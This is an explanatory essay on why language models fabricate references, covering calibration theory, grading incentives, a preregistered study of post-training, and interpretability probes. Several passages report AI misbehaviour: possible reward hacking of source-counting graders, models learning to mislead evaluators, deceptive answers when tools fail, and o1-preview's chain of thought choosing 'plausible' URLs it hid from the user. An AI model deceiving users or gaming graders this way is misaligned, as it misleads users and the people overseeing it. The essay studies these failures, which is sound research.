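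Their argument depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days they gave a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated if the statements it produces with a certain probability appear about that often in real text. Training on text prediction pushes a model towards calibration, because any systematic mismatch makes its predictions worse.

New text always contains some facts that were missing from the training data, so a calibrated model has to leave some probability for statements it has never seen. When the model writes, that probability is spread over specific statements of the same kind as the missing facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch. Nearly all of these statements will be false, because far more of them are possible than are true.

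Kalai and Vempala estimate this probability using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. They take the share of the training data made up of facts that appear exactly once. An item taken out of the data would be new to a model trained on the rest only if its fact appeared nowhere else, so this share estimates how often the next item will be new. If half of all posts about lunches describe a lunch mentioned nowhere else, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes.

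Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended this result to models that answer questions and can abstain. With 99% probability, a model's error rate is at least

s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose question appears only once, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated.

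Suppose a training corpus mentions academic works 100 million times, and 20 million of those mentions are of works it mentions only once. Then s is 20%. There are so many false references that 2/E is practically zero, and the third term is about 1.5 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore get at least 18.5% of references wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model can keep its error rate down to about s, so the bound can't explain rates far above that.

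A fifth of mentions is very different from a fifth of works, as these two made-up corpora show:

| | Corpus A | Corpus B |
|---|---|---|
| Works mentioned once | 20 million | 6 million |
| Works mentioned eight times | 10 million | 24 million |
| Total mentions | 100 million | 198 million |
| Share of works that appear once | 67% | 20% |
| **Share of mentions that are of such works (s)** | **20%** | **3%** |

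The bound uses the last row. In Corpus B, a fifth of the works appear only once, but the minimum error rate for a calibrated model is only about 3% of references.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by training very simple language models on 10,000 facts about films. As the share of facts that appeared once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The hallucination rate could stay below that share because the models also became less calibrated. In a second experiment, Miao and Kearns deliberately made models overconfident by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. This cut hallucination by up to 40% without reducing accuracy, as one would expect if calibration is part of the problem. The second experiment also covered larger models given extra training on made-up biographies. Both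 were small, controlled tests, and they don't show how large the effect is in a commercial chatbot.

*Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of Kalai and Vempala's bound becomes uninformative once the training data are large enough relative to the number of plausible unseen statements. An extra assumption about the probabilities of unseen facts removes this problem. The problem matters little for references, because the number of plausible false ones is enormous.

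### Why writing is harder than checking

Kalai and colleagues derive a more general result from a simpler task, which is to decide whether a given statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are false ones picked at random. Any language model can take this test if we count it as accepting every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/E, where E is now the number of plausible false statements. If V is the number of valid ones, then

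error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − V/E − δ

A model can fail the test in two ways. It can accept a false statement, which means it gives that statement a probability above 1/E. Each false statement makes up only 1/(2E) of the test, so the mistake adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate in writing as to its error rate on the test. The model can also reject true statements. If it is calibrated, it gives all the statements below that threshold, taken together, the same probability as they have in real text. Each one gets very little, and few of them are true, so nearly all of that probability must fall on false statements.

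If the training data never mention a person's birthday, a model that always names a date can do no better than give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one. The right date makes up half of the test, so the model's error rate on the test is 1/2, and the formula gives an error rate in writing of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A date picked at random is also wrong 99.7% of the time. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

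The general result means that whatever makes true statements hard to tell from false ones also causes errors in the text a model generates. One such cause is missing information, and another is poor representation of the information available. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, which has one. Language models process tokens, which often contain several letters, so counting letters is difficult. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, DeepSeek-R1 counts letters reliably because it first spells the word out in its chain of thought.

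### Why references suit this failure

Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical need for a model to invent titles, because publications usually appear more than once in its training data. Authors want people to know about their work, so even a paper that nobody cites is usually on its author's website and in several indexes, except perhaps when it is brand new. The version of the paper in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), keeps this view and suggests that models could be inventing titles because they represent them poorly. A neural network has to store titles along with everything else it has learned, and it is less reliable than a database built from the same data.

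The best evidence on this comes from *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), in which Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of 20 computer science topics. Of the 100 references, 15 were completely correct, 68 were real papers with some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper. Among the real papers, the more often a paper had been cited, the closer the model's version was to the true reference (a correlation of 0.75). Accuracy began to climb steeply at around 90 citations, and references became nearly perfect at around 1,250. These thresholds are rough, since they come from one model and one small sample.

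A paper with 90 citations has surely appeared in the training data many times, yet GPT-4.1 often got the details of such papers wrong. This supports the view that facts appearing only once in the training data are a small part of the problem. A model may need to see a reference hundreds of times to reproduce it exactly, and most papers never appear that often. Training on more text improves a model's recall of moderately well-known papers, but it also adds new papers that the model has barely seen. Kalai and Vempala note that in many natural distributions, a constant share of items appears exactly once however large the dataset becomes.

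The parts of a reference are also hard to work out from one another. A model that has learned English grammar can write a correct sentence it has never seen, but no rule leads from a paper's title to its second author or page numbers. Niimi found that GPT-4.1 learned titles and first authors earliest, while co-authors and journals were almost always wrong until a paper had about 1,000 citations. Topaz and colleagues likewise found that a correct first author often comes with invented co-authors. The way people write about papers may explain this, since a blog post may mention the title and first author but is unlikely to list everyone else.

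Niimi also reports that citation counts made no difference to whether the model got the year right, and concludes that the model guesses the year from when the topic was popular. The prompt may be a better explanation, because it asked for "recent" papers and included a template with 2023 as the sample year. Five of the six faulty references Niimi prints from the experiment are dated 2023. Topaz and colleagues, who used a different prompt, found that models rarely got the year wrong.

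Because references follow a fixed format, a model can always complete one, whether or not it remembers the work. When asked about a marketing technique, GPT-4.1 once combined authors from one paper, the start of a title from another and the name of a real journal. Even famous papers are sometimes mixed up this way. For a well-known paper on generative adversarial networks, the model listed Ian Goodfellow and his co-authors but gave a title that sounds like a survey of the field, which they never wrote. Several well-known papers have very similar titles, and Niimi suggests that the model blended them. Niimi's prompt allowed blank fields, but it required five papers and no explanation, so the model had little room to say that it didn't know.

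### How right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

The statistical argument applies only to models that are close to calibrated, which mainly means base models. Post-training can reduce errors by making a model less calibrated in this sense, so that it stops assigning probability to the unseen facts that real text would contain. The argument therefore doesn't explain why finished assistants still invent things, which Kalai and colleagues attribute to how developers grade them.

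Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average, while saying "I don't know" earns none. Even with a 1% chance of being right, guessing scores higher on average. Students have the same incentive in exams that don't deduct points for wrong answers, and many of them answer every question.

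Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, in which other models grade answers to real users' questions on a ten-point scale. Graders are instructed to give 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair response that contains hallucinations. An "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

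Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the question and to penalise wrong answers by t/(1 − t) points. A correct answer still earns 1 and an abstention earns 0. If the chance of being right is p, an answer earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 3, so the 30% guess earns 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2.)

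| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score, 30% sure | Average score, 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and American college entrance exams once used them. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty. In the *Nature* version, they call this an "open rubric" and test it on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

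The clearest result comes from comparing two OpenAI models. Without a stated rubric, the older o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. Ordinary grading ranks o4-mini higher, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the question stated that only correct answers counted, GPT-5-mini stopped declining and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini, so it knew at least as much as the older model. It answered an additional 62% or so of the questions but gained only 5.8 percentage points in accuracy. This suggests that fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right, and that GPT-5-mini had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong.

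The other experiment tested a simple way to reduce errors in four larger models. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. Without a stated rubric, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, while its wrong answers fell from about 44% to about 14%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject this method, even though it removed about two-thirds of the errors. With an open rubric, the method improved the scores of all four models at every penalty.

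That second finding is less impressive than it sounds because it tested a different fix. When there was no penalty, abstaining could never help, so the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. Telling a model the penalty was also not enough by itself. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the extra check, so they would have done better by never answering.

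Kalai and colleagues show that right-or-wrong tests reward guessing, and they assume that developers choose data, methods and models to raise their scores. This assumption is plausible, but experiments on post-training are needed to find out whether the tests caused the guessing.

### What AA-Omniscience measures

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test called AA-Omniscience that does penalise wrong answers. Models answer from memory, and the original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). The questions are about facts in general, not references, so the results are only indirect evidence about citations.

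Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting answered 79% of all questions correctly in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, which is the highest accuracy of any model. It also has the best net score, 67, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It therefore got about 12% of the questions wrong, and declined or only partly answered the remaining 9%.

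The hallucination rate counts wrong answers as a share of only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. For Fable, that is 12 out of 21, or about 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true value could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. It does not mean that 57% of Fable's answers are false. Comparing Fable with an imaginary model that gives just as many wrong answers but knows less makes this clearer:

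| | Claude Fable 5.2 | Imaginary model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79% | 50% |
| Wrong | 12% | 12% |
| Declined or partly answered | 9% | 38% |
| Net score | 67 | 38 |
| Wrong answers as a share of right and wrong answers | 13% | 19% |
| **Hallucination rate** | **57%** | **24%** |

The imaginary model's answers are less reliable than Fable's, yet its hallucination rate is less than half as high. As a model learns more, it has fewer questions left to fail, so each wrong answer raises its hallucination rate by more. Even a careful model can therefore have a high rate. If a model answered only when it was 90% sure, was right on 90% of the questions it answered and got 79% of all questions correct, it would get about 9% wrong and have a hallucination rate of about 42%.

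Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Whatever its accuracy, it answered at most about 4% of all questions wrongly, which is a third of Fable's figure. The three best net scores all belong to versions of Fable, which implies that Carbon got at most about two-thirds of the questions right. It gives fewer correct answers than Fable but rarely guesses when it would be wrong. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has a rate of only 8%. A model can evidently improve at answering questions without improving at declining those it can't answer, and the reverse is also true.

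The first version of the test, released in November 2025, showed the same thing. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models gave more wrong answers than correct ones, and the best net scores were barely above zero. Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy, but Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, had the lowest hallucination rate, less than a third of the rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

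Scores on v1 and v1.1 are not comparable. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on v1.1 than on v1 without having got any worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led an earlier v1 leaderboard with 33. Fable's 67 on the harder v1.1 is about double that, so the best models have clearly improved, but the difference between the two scores does not measure by how much.

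AA-Omniscience is also relevant to the complaint that tests of hallucination never count for much. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it is one of the nine tests in the company's Intelligence Index, a widely used overall ranking, so a developer can now lose places by letting a model guess. But the net score deducts only one point for a wrong answer, so a model still gains on average by giving any answer that is more than 50% likely to be right. Most people would want a much higher threshold for a reference in a court filing.

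### Could a model simply abstain?

Kalai and colleagues accept that a model can always say "I don't know" instead of inventing an answer. They describe a program that would never hallucinate, which looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, does simple sums with a calculator, and declines everything else. Their theorem doesn't rule out such a program, because it is badly calibrated as a predictor of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

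So fabrication is avoidable, but avoiding it limits what a model can do. The database program, for example, would be useless for most of what people ask. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text. In practice, a model that declines too readily withholds references it would have got right. Abstaining helps only if the model can tell which of its references are doubtful. In the 26-model comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 refused often, but its remaining references were no more reliable than an older model's.

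OpenAI argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer. Even models that know much more will therefore sometimes need to abstain. For example, a user can ask for a paper that supports a claim nobody has ever published evidence for. Even if a model had memorised every paper in existence, the correct response would be that there isn't one.

A harder objection is that better tests may not change what users want. People who ask a chatbot for five sources may prefer five presented confidently to two and an admission that it can't provide more, particularly if they never check them. If developers train models on users' ratings, or lose customers to a rival whose chatbot always answers, changing how a leaderboard scores answers may do little to reduce guessing. A related problem, acknowledged in the *Nature* paper, is that users rarely state a confidence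 threshold. A model could learn to guess less when a question mentions a penalty, but still guess as often as before when it doesn't.

Kalai and colleagues answer that the right threshold depends on the situation. Inventing the meaning of an acronym does little harm, whereas inventing the weight limit of a lift could kill someone. Testing a model at several thresholds shows whether it can adjust. If it can, a company that makes software for lawyers, for instance, could put a strict threshold in its instructions to the model, so that its users would never need to mention one. This is a good answer for specialised products, but it doesn't settle what a general chatbot should do when a student asks for sources and says nothing about risk.

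GPT-5-mini is evidence that developers don't always follow the incentives created by right-or-wrong tests. OpenAI released it even though it was less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini, and it declined 63% of the questions when the prompt mentioned no penalty for wrong answers. These tests may still have slowed the move to more cautious models, but neither the theory nor the SimpleQA experiments can show by how much.

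## Whether models invent sources from ignorance or because training rewards it

Ignorance of a suitable paper explains why a model can't give a real reference, but not why it invents one instead of stating that it has none. Perhaps a model that lacks the right reference simply produces the most plausible substitute, and no further cause is needed. Or perhaps post-training encourages invention, because human and automated graders favour answers with sources and rarely check whether the sources are real. That would be reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure is meant to track.

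If ignorance is the main cause, invented references should become rare as models learn more. If training rewards them, a larger model could keep inventing references wherever it lacks knowledge, and developers would have to change what they reward. The two causes can also work together, as they do in the grading argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, but that argument is theoretical and doesn't show how much each contributes.

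### An experiment to separate the two causes

In November 2026, Naboulsi published a study that tried to separate the two explanations. Naboulsi registered the predictions and analysis plan before running any model. The study uses 900 questions, split equally between US federal case law, medicine and other academic research. In each subject, 100 questions concern well-known works, 100 concern obscure works cited 2 to 49 times, and 100 have no real source. To make sure the last group had no answer, Naboulsi searched four databases for each made-up title and discarded any that came close to a real one.

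A model is unlikely to remember an obscure work, and it can't remember one that doesn't exist. Naboulsi reasoned that if ignorance causes fabrication, models should behave similarly when asked about either. If rewards cause it, their behaviour should differ, because an honest answer would give a real reference if the work exists and say there is none if it doesn't. The registered prediction was that post-training would increase fabrication most for obscure works, where Naboulsi thought the incentive to fabricate was greatest.

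The models were twelve open-weight checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model that anyone can download. They came from three families: Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters, Tülu 3 with 70 billion, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. Each family supplied a base model and the versions that followed supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and the final stage of training. Every checkpoint answered every question under four prompts, for a total of 43,200 responses:

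- The question alone.
- The question with a request for at least two academic citations.
- The question with a note that admitting uncertainty is better than giving a wrong citation.
- The question with a request for a long, thorough answer, but no mention of sources.

### What happens when the user asks for citations

Asking for citations raised the share of responses with an invented reference from 34.2% to 73.7% in the post-trained models, but lowered it from 9.0% to 0.8% in the base models. These are estimates that weight the kinds of question equally. The raw share rose from 39.5% to 68.9% in the post-trained models and fell from 15.8% to 2.5% in the base models. Since only the prompt changed, the request must have caused the rise.

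The base models hardly cited anything, so their low figures are not evidence that they cite carefully. The OLMo 2 base model gave a citation in 5.3% of its responses, compared with 76.3% for the finished version. Together, the three base models produced only about 5% of the study's 40,840 citations.

Naboulsi later added three more checkpoints, including a fourth base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters. Its raw rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when the prompt asked for citations, as it did in post-trained models, and Naboulsi doesn't know why. With all fifteen checkpoints, the estimate for base models fell only slightly, from 11.9% to 10.1%, while the rise in post-trained models was almost the same as before. So the drop in base models may be a quirk of the first three, but the rise in post-trained models seems reliable.

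A request for citations might also lead to longer answers, which have more room for references. The prompt that asked for length without mentioning sources tests this. The table gives results for the post-trained models in the original twelve, with and without a correction to the checking procedure:

| Prompt | Responses with an invented reference, corrected | Without the correction |
|---|---|---|
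| Question alone | 34.2% | 31.7% |
| Long answer, no mention of sources | 45.5% | 44.7% |
| At least two citations | 73.7% | 57.2% |

The correction was necessary because the original plan accepted any citation that the databases seemed to confirm. Naboulsi checked 20 of these by hand and found that 8 were fabricated. An AI judge with web search then reviewed 6,852 of the accepted citations and rejected about 27% as fabrications. The request for citations has a larger effect than the request for length in both columns, by about 28 percentage points in one and 13 in the other.

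An earlier pilot on a Claude Haiku model had the opposite result. Asking for a long answer multiplied the odds of a fabrication by about 6, and asking for citations by about 3. The pilot was the study's only test of a commercial model. Naboulsi treated it as exploratory, but it is a good reason not to assume that the main result applies to the chatbots most people use.

Part of the rise also comes from responses containing more citations, because one invented reference is enough for a response to count as fabricated. If a model invents half of its references, a response with one reference has a 50% chance of containing a fabrication, and a response with two has a 75% chance. Across the twelve checkpoints, the request raised the average number of citations per response from 0.87 to 1.48.

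In the analysis of fifteen checkpoints, Naboulsi checked how much this matters. Asking for citations increased the odds of a fabrication 6.75 times as much in post-trained models as in base models. Adjusting for the number of citations reduced that figure to 2.28. The adjustment can't cleanly separate citing more from citing less reliably, because the request changes the number of citations. But a good part of the effect seems to come from models supplying the quantity the user asked for.

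The note about uncertainty had the opposite effect, reducing the share of responses with any citation from 67.7% to 31.9%. Even these fairly small models cited less when the prompt made that acceptable.

### The failed prediction about obscure works

On questions about obscure works, the estimated share of responses with an invented reference rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for post-trained models. It rose about as steeply on questions about famous works, although the increase had been predicted to be concentrated on obscure ones. It rose more slowly on questions with no real source. Naboulsi mentions that the rate on these questions may have started high and had less room to rise, but did not test this.

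Naboulsi registered an experiment with 23 checkpoints but ran only 12, which left a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. With 15 checkpoints the chance was 83%, and the result went slightly against the prediction, with a shallower rise for obscure works than for famous ones. The prediction therefore probably failed because it is wrong for models of this kind, not just because there was too little data.

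That is weaker evidence against reward hacking than it seems, because the prediction follows only loosely from the hypothesis. A model that has forgotten an obscure paper may be unable to tell that the paper exists, so it can't treat the question differently from one with no answer. A grader who never looks up references would also reward an invented one equally in both cases. Training would then be expected to increase fabrication everywhere, which is roughly what happened. Naboulsi suggests something similar, citing Qi and colleagues (2026), who found that reward-seeking behaviour spread far beyond the tasks that had trained it. Naboulsi rightly gives this reading no evidential weight, because a broad rise would also be expected if post-training simply taught models to answer in the style of an assistant.

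The timing of the rise is more of a problem for the reward explanation. Most of it came with supervised fine-tuning, which relies on example answers and involves no grader:

| Stage | Share of responses with any citation | Odds of a fabrication, relative to the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 15% | 1 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 61% | 10 |
| After preference optimisation | 80% | 17 |
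| Final version | 80% | 17 |

The first column is an average over the three families. Fabrication rose along with citing in general, which fits a simple explanation: models learn from examples that good answers contain references, then produce references whether or not they remember any. Rewards may still have contributed. Preference optimisation raised the odds by a further 70% or so, and the example answers might have come from people or models that had learned to please a grader. But reinforcement learning, the stage people most often blame for reward hacking, produced no measurable increase here.

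### Whether a careless grader would reward invented sources

Reward hacking also requires a grader that would reward the bad behaviour. Naboulsi built a crude one, a statistical model that uses four surface features of a response: how many citations it has, whether they follow the usual format, whether the authors sound plausible, and whether the venues sound plausible. It has no information about whether the cited works exist. Naboulsi trained it on responses from the Tülu models and then tested it on 3,600 pairs of OLMo 2 responses, one from the base model and one from the finished version. It scored the finished model's response higher in 85.8% of pairs.

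Nearly all of that preference came from the number of citations, with the grader mostly favouring whichever response had more. Of the 904 pairs where both responses had the same number, all but 48 were ties, and the finished model's win rate was 51.6%, counting each tie as half a win. So there is little sign that convincing names and journals affected the grader's choices.

This shows that a grader who counts sources without checking them would favour models that invent many. Naboulsi didn't test whether the graders used to train Tülu or OLMo 2 worked this way, but cites a more direct precedent. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2024), models trained on human feedback learned to mislead the people evaluating them, although nobody had intended to train them to do so.

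### What would settle the question

Naboulsi's answer to whether fake citations are reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven". Instruction-following would explain the main result just as well, because post-trained models do what users ask more readily than base models do. A model that obeys a request for two citations but can't check them will invent some even if no grader rewarded it for that. The prompt about length rules out the explanation that models fabricate more because they write more, but it can't rule out instruction-following.

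The measurements also cover only models with between 8 and 72 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest ones. Naboulsi alone labelled the citations used to validate the AI judge, so the labels have no independent check. In a sample of 150, about 80% of the citations the judge called fabricated really were, and the whole procedure missed about a fifth of the real fabrications. The judge also became stricter partway through the work, though Naboulsi found no clear sign that this favoured one prompt over another in the main comparison. The differences between prompts are too large for errors of this size to explain, but the exact percentages may be inaccurate.

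A decisive experiment would train two copies of the same model, rewarding one for citing sources and the other for citing sources that exist. If the first invented many more references, reward would be the cause. Naboulsi's study could not test this because all its models had already finished training.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), its report on the model's safety tests, describes a similar problem in tasks that don't involve references. According to OpenAI, models can learn to trick fallible graders during reinforcement learning, because successful attempts earn a high reward. To counter this, OpenAI gave GPT-5's reasoning model impossible tasks, such as looking something up with a broken browser, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do them. In later tests, the model gave deceptive responses 11% of the time when the browsing tool failed, compared with 61% for its predecessor,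 o3. When a question referred to a missing image, the rate was 9%, compared with 87% for o3.

These large improvements suggest that changing the reward can make a model much more likely to admit that it lacks the information it needs. But GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, and the tests closely resemble the training tasks. The results show that rewards can reduce this kind of invention, but they don't establish that rewards caused it.

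### Questioning a model about its own references

Neither explanation establishes whether a model has any information that a reference is false while generating it. If it does, better training could teach the model to use that information, but if it doesn't, asking the model to be more honest about its sources will achieve little.

*Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) tested this by questioning models about titles they had just produced. The researchers asked each of six models for five references on each of 200 computer science topics, and counted a title as invented if a web search for the exact title found nothing. GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles, the original ChatGPT model 59.6%, and the largest Llama 2 model 66.2%.

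The researchers then questioned each model in fresh conversations, using two methods. In the direct method, they asked ten times whether the paper exists and counted how often the model said yes. In the indirect method, they asked who wrote the paper in three separate conversations and compared the answers. They borrowed the idea from detectives, who interview witnesses separately and ask open questions. A model that remembers a paper should name the same authors each time, while one that is making them up will probably name different people.

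Both methods worked quite well for GPT-4. Given one real and one invented title picked at random, the indirect method scored the real one higher about 88% of the time, and the best version of the direct question did about as well. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Combining the two kinds of question worked best for every model. The indirect method did better than the direct one for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, but neither was effective for the smaller Llama 2 models.

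The test can miss an invented source whose title resembles a real one, because the model may then give consistent answers. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, and in all three conversations it listed the authors from a real textbook called *Introduction to Operations Research*. Real papers can also fail the test if the model remembers the title but not the authors. That could be common, since Topaz and colleagues often found real papers cited with invented co-authors.

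Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the problem may lie more in how models generate text than in what they have learned, since the same model that invents a title can often recognise it as doubtful. This fits Kalai and colleagues' finding that writing valid statements is harder than checking them, but it seems to conflict with the *GhostCite* test, in which 2025 models did worse than guessing at telling valid references from invalid ones. One likely reason is that *GhostCite* required a yes-or-no answer. A model that answers yes to nearly everything will fail such a test, but it may still answer yes more often for real papers than for invented ones, which is all that Agrawal and colleagues' 2023 measure requires.

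The fresh conversations also don't show what happened while GPT-4 was writing the list. A person who blurts out a wrong name may realise the mistake when someone repeats it a minute later. To learn whether a model has the information as it writes, researchers have to examine its internal workings.

### Internal signals for familiar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such information in Google's 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, then repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of components, few of which are active at once. They ran it on questions about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

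Some components were active almost only for known names, and others almost only for unknown ones. One of the components for unknown names responded to the song "Turquoise Submarine" and the film *20 Angry Men*, while its counterpart for known names responded to "Yellow Submarine" and *12 Angry Men*. The same components distinguished known from unknown names across all four kinds of name, so they seem to track familiarity in general.

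The researchers then changed the strength of these components to see whether they affect behaviour. They asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the component for unknown names made the model decline almost every time, and it even declined to answer a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the component for known names made it slightly less likely to decline. When asked about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, the unaltered model declined, but the model with the known-name component strengthened invented an answer. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

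Ferrando and colleagues found these components using the base model, before any post-training, but the components also controlled refusals in the chat model. This suggests that post-training used a signal that was already there. Google had included examples of declining to answer in Gemma's post-training to reduce hallucination. Post-training can therefore teach a model to hold back as well as to invent, presumably depending on the examples and rewards that developers choose.

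In 2025, Anthropic researchers described a similar mechanism in more detail in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that misdescribed its own addition. A group of "can't answer" components is active by default when a user asks a question, and pushes the model towards an apology. Components for familiar people and topics switch that group off. Michael Jordan's name activates them, so the model answers "Basketball" when asked for his sport. The "can't answer" group stays active when the question is about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, and the model declines to answer. When the researchers activated the familiar-name components during the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport.

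The study also traced one invented citation. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. It said it couldn't confidently name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the familiar-name components, which was enough to inhibit the "can't answer" group. When the researchers suppressed the familiar-name components strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper by Karpathy.

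On this account, the model recognises the author's name but can't retrieve the papers, and recognising the name is enough to let an answer through. The model then gives the most plausible title it can. This could also explain why GPT-4.1, in Niimi's study, credited Ian Goodfellow and his co-authors with a paper they never wrote. The mechanism may be especially unhelpful for ordinary requests for sources. A request for five papers on depression contains nothing unfamiliar, so it would not trigger a check that responds to unfamiliar names.

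The evidence for this is still limited. The Karpathy case is a single example, and the researchers had to change the components far beyond their normal range to get clear effects. Activating the unfamiliar-name components did not by itself make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan, so other parts of the model must be involved.

### Probing for invented references

Naboulsi looked for a signal in references themselves, using probes on the activations of the smaller Tülu 3 model. The first probe learned to tell true general statements from false ones, such as answers to science questions, and scored 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On 4,587 references that the model had produced, about half of them fabricated, it scored 0.43, no better than probes trained on scrambled labels. The pattern it had learned for true and false statements therefore did not help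 identify invented references.

Naboulsi trained a second probe directly on half of the references and tested it on the other half, which came from different questions. It scored 0.89 at separating real from fabricated references. To check that it wasn't just detecting hard questions, Naboulsi trained another probe to predict how readily the base model cites anything in response to each question. That probe scored 0.52 on the same task, so difficulty, at least on this rough measure, doesn't explain the result.

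The probe that scored 0.89 could be picking up something other than doubt, so its score doesn't establish that recklessness is a better human analogy than confabulation. Activations contain information about wording, and invented titles may tend to be more generic than real ones. Comparing the probe with a classifier that reads only the printed text would show how much the activations add. Naboulsi claims only that a signal correlated with fabrication is present, not that the model knows a reference is fake. It is also unclear whether the model uses the signal, because Naboulsi read it without trying to change it. The test covered only a compressed copy of one small model.

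### When the chain of thought admits that it can't look sources up

A model's chain of thought sometimes contains plainer evidence. The best-known case is a conversation about brownies that OpenAI (2024) describes in the system card for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. The model had given a recipe with a few references, and the user asked for more references. The chain of thought contained a plan to provide "actual or plausible links" and a note that the model "cannot retrieve actual URLs, so should format plausible ones". The answer listed twelve references with links and descriptions, but didn't mention that the model couldn't retrieve URLs. According to OpenAI, none of the twelve references existed.

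OpenAI used GPT-4o to check the chains of thought and answers for 102,443 artificial prompts, and it flagged 811 responses (0.79%) as deceptive. Of these, 389 (0.38% of the total) were what OpenAI calls intentional hallucinations, meaning the chain of thought contained some evidence that the model was aware its answer was wrong. They occurred mainly when a prompt asked for articles, books, websites or similar sources.

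The 0.38% is a share of all responses, and most of the prompts probably didn't ask for references. The rate among those that did must have been higher, but OpenAI doesn't report it. The monitor was 92% accurate on a small test set, but we can't infer from that how many of the 389 it classified correctly. The monitor could also catch only cases where the model wrote down its doubts.

People disagree about how to interpret the brownie case. OpenAI says it found no sign that the model deceived users for any reason other than to satisfy their requests. *Why is o1 so deceptive*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that this is unconvincing because a user who asks for references obviously wants real ones. A commenter replies that the first link names a real baking website with many brownie recipes, and that GPT-4o seemed to treat the link as real. Models can also sometimes recall a working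 address from memory. On this reading, the model was guessing addresses that might well exist.

The words "actual or plausible" partly support the commenter. They show that the model could not check the links and treated a plausible link as acceptable, but not that it had identified any particular link as false. That is still closer to recklessness than to honest error, since the model mentioned the limitation in its chain of thought and left it out of its answer.

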